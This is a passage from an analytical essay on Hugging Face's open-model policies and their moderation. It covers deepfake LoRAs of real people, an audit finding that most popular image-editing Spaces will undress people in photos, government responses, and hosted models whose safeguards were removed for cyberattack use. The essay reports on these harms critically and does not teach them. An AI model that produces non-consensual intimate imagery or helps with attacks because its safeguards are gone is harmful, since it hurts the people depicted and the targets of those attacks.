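- **Cloud-based or API:** outside programs can send it requests, which the developer can monitor and limit.
- **Downloadable:** users get the weights, but the developer may withhold other parts, such as the training data.
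- **Fully open:** everything is available, as with BLOOM.

Each step towards openness makes outside research easier and control harder. Solaiman worried that closed systems would concentrate power in a few large companies, mostly in Western countries, whose staff could face punishment for criticising them. A developer cannot tell from the levels alone which one to choose, and the intermediate ones can fail, as when Stability AI began with a hosted version of Stable Diffusion and the weights leaked 12 days later.

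Hugging Face made a similar argument in written evidence to a House of Lords committee in September 2023, saying that harms arise however accessible a model is. It said that developers of a closed model lack outside experts to help reduce its risks, and that people can use a hosted model to produce disinformation. The company accepted that a fully open model "risks misuse".

The Stanford study supports one part of this position. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, and he disagreed with some colleagues who thought open-source models should not exist. He noted that later versions of Stable Diffusion were safer but that their developers disclosed less about the training. But he audited a dataset, not model weights. His findings are a good argument for opening training data to inspection, which he also wanted closed companies to do, but a developer could allow that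 without letting anyone download the model. Other research needs the weights, including some studies of what models memorise and how much energy they use.

Solaiman later moved the discussion from release to access. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model that is available and one that people can use. Practical access depends on resources, ease of use and whether the model suits the user's needs, for example by working in their language. Running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, took at least $200,000 worth of processors in early 2025, more than most researchers or criminals could afford. ChatGPT was closed but needed no technical skill. Solaiman pointed out in a May 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, that the man who blew up a Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel had used ChatGPT to plan the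 attack.

This usefully corrects the assumption that open models are always the easiest to misuse, but it offers little reassurance about image generators. Thiel noted that people could run and even retrain Stable Diffusion at home. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledge that malicious users can run a model locally "while unmonitored" and can misuse free computing credits, citing Hugging Face's own ZeroGPU programme as one example.

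### Where marginal risk holds and where it fails

Yannic Kilcher had defended GPT-4chan by asking what harm it made possible that existing tools did not. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned that question into a procedure for assessing marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, then assesses the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences against it. The analyst then shows what risk the release adds, judges how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

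Hugging Face cited the 2024 paper in its comments that year to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that was studying open weights. The company said that any model makes an attack worse when it offers a new method, it lowers the cost, and the attackers could not build a suitable model themselves. It said an open-weight model could then be riskier than one behind an API if the attackers also needed to retrain it in ways the API did not allow, software could easily recognise the harmful output, and the API's safeguards withstood basic evasion.

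The condition about recognising harmful output matters because a closed service can block only what it can identify. If a fraudulent email reads like an ordinary business letter, a closed model will probably write it too, and keeping the weights private achieves little. The marginal-risk argument is therefore fairly strong for persuasive text. It also holds for some cloned voices. Hugging Face pointed to a fake recording of President Biden that had been traced to an account at ElevenLabs, a hosted service. Hugging Face also claimed that realistic AI output often cost more than human work, but this was a judgement about the models of early 2024 and is weak evidence about later ones.

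For CSAM, Hugging Face's own conditions weigh against open release. Offenders retrain models on pictures of particular victims, which a service that blocks such pictures would prevent. Software can recognise much of the output. Hosted services' safeguards can be evaded, and Hugging Face cited the fake nude images of Taylor Swift as an example, but they still stop many requests that an unfiltered model would fulfil. OpenAI said it had trained its models to refuse requests for sexual content involving minors. Open models should therefore be compared with what a closed service will actually do for an offender, rather than with what its model is technically able to produce.

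People could already swap faces in pictures with older tools, but *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) calls the arrival of open-source diffusion models, the type to which Stable Diffusion belongs, a "significant step-change" that allowed misuse by people without technical expertise. Hugging Face itself told the NTIA that non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent) was the most serious and pressing risk from new models, and gave the effect of openness as one of the reasons.

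The argument also depends on when someone makes the comparison. Once an unsafe model is widely available, each new copy or variant adds very little risk, even though the first release added a great deal. A comparison on release day can also miss later harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that further training after release can weaken a model's protections, and recommends setting triggers for new evaluations.

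Hugging Face told the NTIA that a platform could drastically reduce a model's availability by gating or removing it, although a host that looked only at marginal risk might see no point in removing a widely copied model. It proposed removing models that broke its policies, such as those designed for harassment or intimate imagery. For general-purpose models that people could adapt to such uses, it instead recommended safer training data and research into making weights harder to misuse. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was a general-purpose model that had already been released, so those recommendations came too late to make it safer.

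## Deepfake tools, models without safeguards and pressure from governments, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people after pressure from payment processors. Its users had already begun organising to save the models, and many copies ended up on the Hugging Face Hub. By July the Hub hosted more than 5,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

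### Models of real people

Many of these files were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), add-ons that make an image generator produce a particular person or style. 404 Media found them with the help of Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich who had listed the models that Civitai deleted. Uploaders had given the files generic names such as "Test model", so a moderator who searched the Hub for a celebrity's name would have missed them. A separate website listed whom each file depicted.

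Hugging Face could still have detected disguised models by comparing its uploads with a list of file hashes, much as Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn had suggested for misused models. The Zurich list gave a hash for every deleted model, and the uploaders' own website also identified files by hash, so many of the copies were probably identical to the originals. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions about how it planned to moderate the files.

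It is less clear that all 5,000 models broke the rules. The content policy forbids sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found nothing in it that expressly forbids a model of a real person. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might want those for satire. But the vast majority depicted female celebrities and came from a site that people mainly used for pornography. Hugging Face's Ethics & Society group sets a broader standard than the policy, listing "consentful" technology, which supports the self-determination of the people it affects, among the aspects of ethical AI work. Under that standard, a woman who never agreed to a model of her face has grounds to object even if no one has generated a picture with it.

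The Hub held far fewer of these models than Civitai once had. Civitai deleted at least 50,000, and 404 Media found about a tenth of that number on the Hub, although users were still uploading more. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined both sites, but it appeared in the month of Civitai's ban, too early to measure the move to the Hub. The study analysed the names, descriptions and tags of thousands of downloadable image models. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary, 96% of the deepfake models targeted women, and many showed signs that their makers intended them for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

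Later in July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models whose file names made clear they were for pornographic images of female celebrities. One, which had been on the Hub for almost five months, was for sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. The file names were enough to show that these models broke the content policy, without a list of hashes.

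Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, replied that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people to report such content, but did not say whether the company was looking for it on its own initiative. After Transformer sent links to the models it had found, Hugging Face removed some but did not ban the uploaders, who still had many similar models on the site.

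Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, published in June 2026, found that one user was hosting more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. By then, Hugging Face had removed some or all of the content from most of the uploaders identified in 2025, including the model of the teenage-looking actress, but most of their accounts still appeared to exist. The company seems to have acted mainly on the files that journalists sent it, which is a slow way to deal with bulk uploaders.

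Transformer contrasted this record with *how to stop deepfake porn using ai*, an article that five Hugging Face employees, including Mitchell and Luccioni, wrote for Teen Vogue in 2024 after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread online. The article called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" and said that "responsibility lies with society as a whole". Transformer replied that Hugging Face should take some responsibility itself.

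That is a fair criticism of the company but a weaker one of the five authors, who were Margaret Mitchell, Sasha Luccioni, an engineer, the head of culture and a lawyer. Giada Pistilli, the content policy lead, was not among them, and there is no sign that any of the five decided which models stayed on the platform. But they wrote under their Hugging Face job titles, so readers could reasonably expect the company to act on what they said.

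### The AI Forensics audit

Users had to download the celebrity models and combine them with an image generator. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics examined Spaces, which run in the browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) asked whether popular Spaces had safeguards, whether the models behind them would undress people in images, and whether users were trying to do this.

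For the first question, they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Of the nearly 500 Spaces reviewed, only 3%, or about 15, checked what they produced, and none checked the prompts or pictures users submitted. Most of the 15 relied on a checker that comes with Stable Diffusion and blocks explicit images. The language model may have misread some of the code, and a Space without a filter is still fairly safe if its underlying model refuses harmful requests.

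To check that possibility, the researchers ran a second test on the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a short, plain request to undress her. Seven complied. The test was small, with one picture and one prompt, but the researchers did not try to get around any safeguards. WIRED reported that most of the Spaces were presented as general image editors. Stan (2026) noted in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

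To measure demand, AI Forensics put its own image-editing Spaces on the Hub for a week. They looked like ordinary tools but returned an error message instead of a picture and recorded what users had asked for. They received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, which another AI model sorted into categories. The researchers checked part of its work by hand. They published percentages, which correspond to roughly these numbers:

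| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the previous group | 622 |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

In a later technical note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) put the figure for children at "up to 4.5%" of cases, slightly below the 4.9% that the original percentages imply. Their figure would be about 49 cases if they meant all 1,081 requests. They did not explain the difference, but it hardly changes the finding.

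These are counts of requests. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they could not tell how many people made them. Someone who got an error message might have reworded the request and tried again, which would have counted as two requests. The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

Bouchaud and Semenzin called 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. This is doubtful, since they did not measure traffic on other Spaces, and a new tool might attract an unusually large share of users whom other services have refused. The experiment shows that people bring such requests to ordinary-looking editors on the Hub, and the researchers recorded several hundred within a week.

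Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person, so most of the apparent victims were not celebrities like those depicted in the Civitai models. Removing all those models would not have protected these victims, because an image editor needs only a photograph, which a classmate or former partner can easily supply.

### Whether Hugging Face could do more

Hugging Face's reply to the audit is known mainly from a letter by Senator Maggie Hassan, who cited WIRED's reporting. According to the letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and was working to address it. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan attributes these statements to the company and does not name a member of the ethics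 team. WIRED reported that some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after it contacted Hugging Face, but could not tell whether its enquiry was the reason.

The technical objection is partly right, because Spaces run code written by their users and one filter may not fit every program. Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, had overstated the case when he told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily filter" what goes in and out of a system.

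AI Forensics then built a prototype that avoids the problem by testing the Spaces rather than monitoring all their users. It sends a Space a picture with a request to undress the person, then checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches the original. It compares faces because sexual images can be consensual or fictional, and the researchers wanted to detect only those that preserve a particular person's identity. Of the 55 image-editing Spaces then trending on the Hub, 83% used Gradio, a framework that lets other programs send requests automatically. The prototype found several Spaces that could undress people.

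Bouchaud and Faddoul conceded that the prototype would miss some abuse. The threshold for a matching face is arbitrary, and some users had asked for degrading pictures in which the woman stayed dressed. The prototype also cannot recognise a celebrity when the user supplies no photograph. It is still good evidence that Hugging Face could find many of the riskiest Spaces and have a person review them. It does not yet show that a platform could rely on its results to remove Spaces automatically, because Bouchaud and Faddoul did not report how often it was wrong.

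Deciding what to do with the Spaces that Hugging Face finds is harder. If seven of nine leading editors fail the test, removing every failure would take down much of a popular category, including tools that people use to restore old photographs. Hugging Face could instead require authors to add an output check before they can run an image editor on its computers. A few already do this, so the obstacle is more likely to be a reluctance to impose work on uploaders than a technical difficulty.

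### Pressure from governments

Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, wrote to Clément Delangue on 30 July 2026, two days after the audit appeared. She asked how image-editing Spaces were reviewed before they became public, how many Spaces the company had found that could make NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried filtering prompts or outputs, what technical limits had stopped it, and how victims could notify the company. The deadline was 20 August, but it is unclear whether Delangue replied. The answers would be valuable because outsiders can count the harmful tools they find on the Hub but not the ones moderators have already removed.

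Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the findings to the European Commission. She also referred them to Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal online content, and to Arcom, the media and internet regulator. The Commission said it was examining the audit, according to Brandstätter (2026) in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*.

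Until then, the law had mostly targeted people who make or share the images. Transformer noted in June 2026 that neither the United States nor Britain had a ban in force on distributing tools like those on the Hub, although Britain had passed one. The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits placing on the EU market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates NCII or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Bouchaud and Semenzin say the ban covers both systems designed to generate such material and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it.

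Stan had argued in July that the ban would miss the point because the tools on Hugging Face are not apps. That seems too pessimistic about Spaces. An image editor that anyone can use in a browser is a working AI system, and describing it as general-purpose should not exempt it if it lacks reasonable safeguards. Liability is less certain, because the uploader writes the code but Hugging Face often supplies the computers. A LoRA file is a harder case because it does nothing until someone combines it with an image generator.

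The Commission did not specify a model host's duties when it announced the ban, and its draft guidelines were open for comment until January 2027. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, it also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but not Hugging Face, what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. For now, it is safest for Hugging Face to assume that Spaces capable of digitally undressing people need effective safeguards, while its obligations for downloadable files remain unsettled.

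### Models without safeguards

In November 2026 the question of what a model is for came up again, this time over cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the Hub had held more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, only about 0.2% of all models on the Hub. The figure is based on tags rather than tests of what the models can do. Some of the tagged models may be weak or nearly identical to one another, and some untagged models may also lack safeguards.

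The content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that answers every question is not necessarily designed for any of these purposes, so the policy allows at least some models without safeguards. Hugging Face enforced the rule in early October, when it took down a model that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Several of the uploader's other models without safeguards stayed on the Hub. One was closely related to the deleted model, but its name did not mention attacks, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it.

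Judging models by their stated purpose rewards uploaders for choosing vague names, as the people who moved the Civitai files had already discovered. Hugging Face also applied this standard inconsistently. It removed one model openly marketed for offensive security but left others available, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. The company did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently.

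Critics of hosting pointed to what these models can now do. Anthropic had found in September that one recent open-weight model could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, with its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called such models "certainly problematic". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed.

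Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, said that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reported his claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. Woodward acknowledged that security professionals find such models useful for investigating vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thought the benefits did not outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher who has studied how models refuse requests, was torn and wanted people to be able to customise models without removing nearly all their restrictions.

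Weidmann's argument is stronger for models in general than for those the policy already addresses with a clear rule. Removing a model's safeguards makes it more willing to help but not more capable, and anyone with the original weights and some skill can do it. Hosting the result therefore adds risk mostly by saving unskilled attackers a step. But this does not justify hosting models whose makers advertise them for attacks. Defenders who need a model without safeguards could still get one through gated access with real checks on applicants, as Lauren Oakden-Rayner proposed for GPT-4chan.

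### The sale to Nvidia

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the Hub would stay open to models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. Stokel-Walker referred to the purchase in November, but it is unclear whether the deal has closed.

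Huang said that Nvidia's engineering and infrastructure could improve the platform's safety and its evaluation of models, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026). Neither company appears to have announced changes to the content policy, moderation or the ethics team. Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub, so its staff would upload to a platform that their own employer moderates. The sale should at least make lack of money a less convincing reason not to test Spaces or review repeat uploaders.
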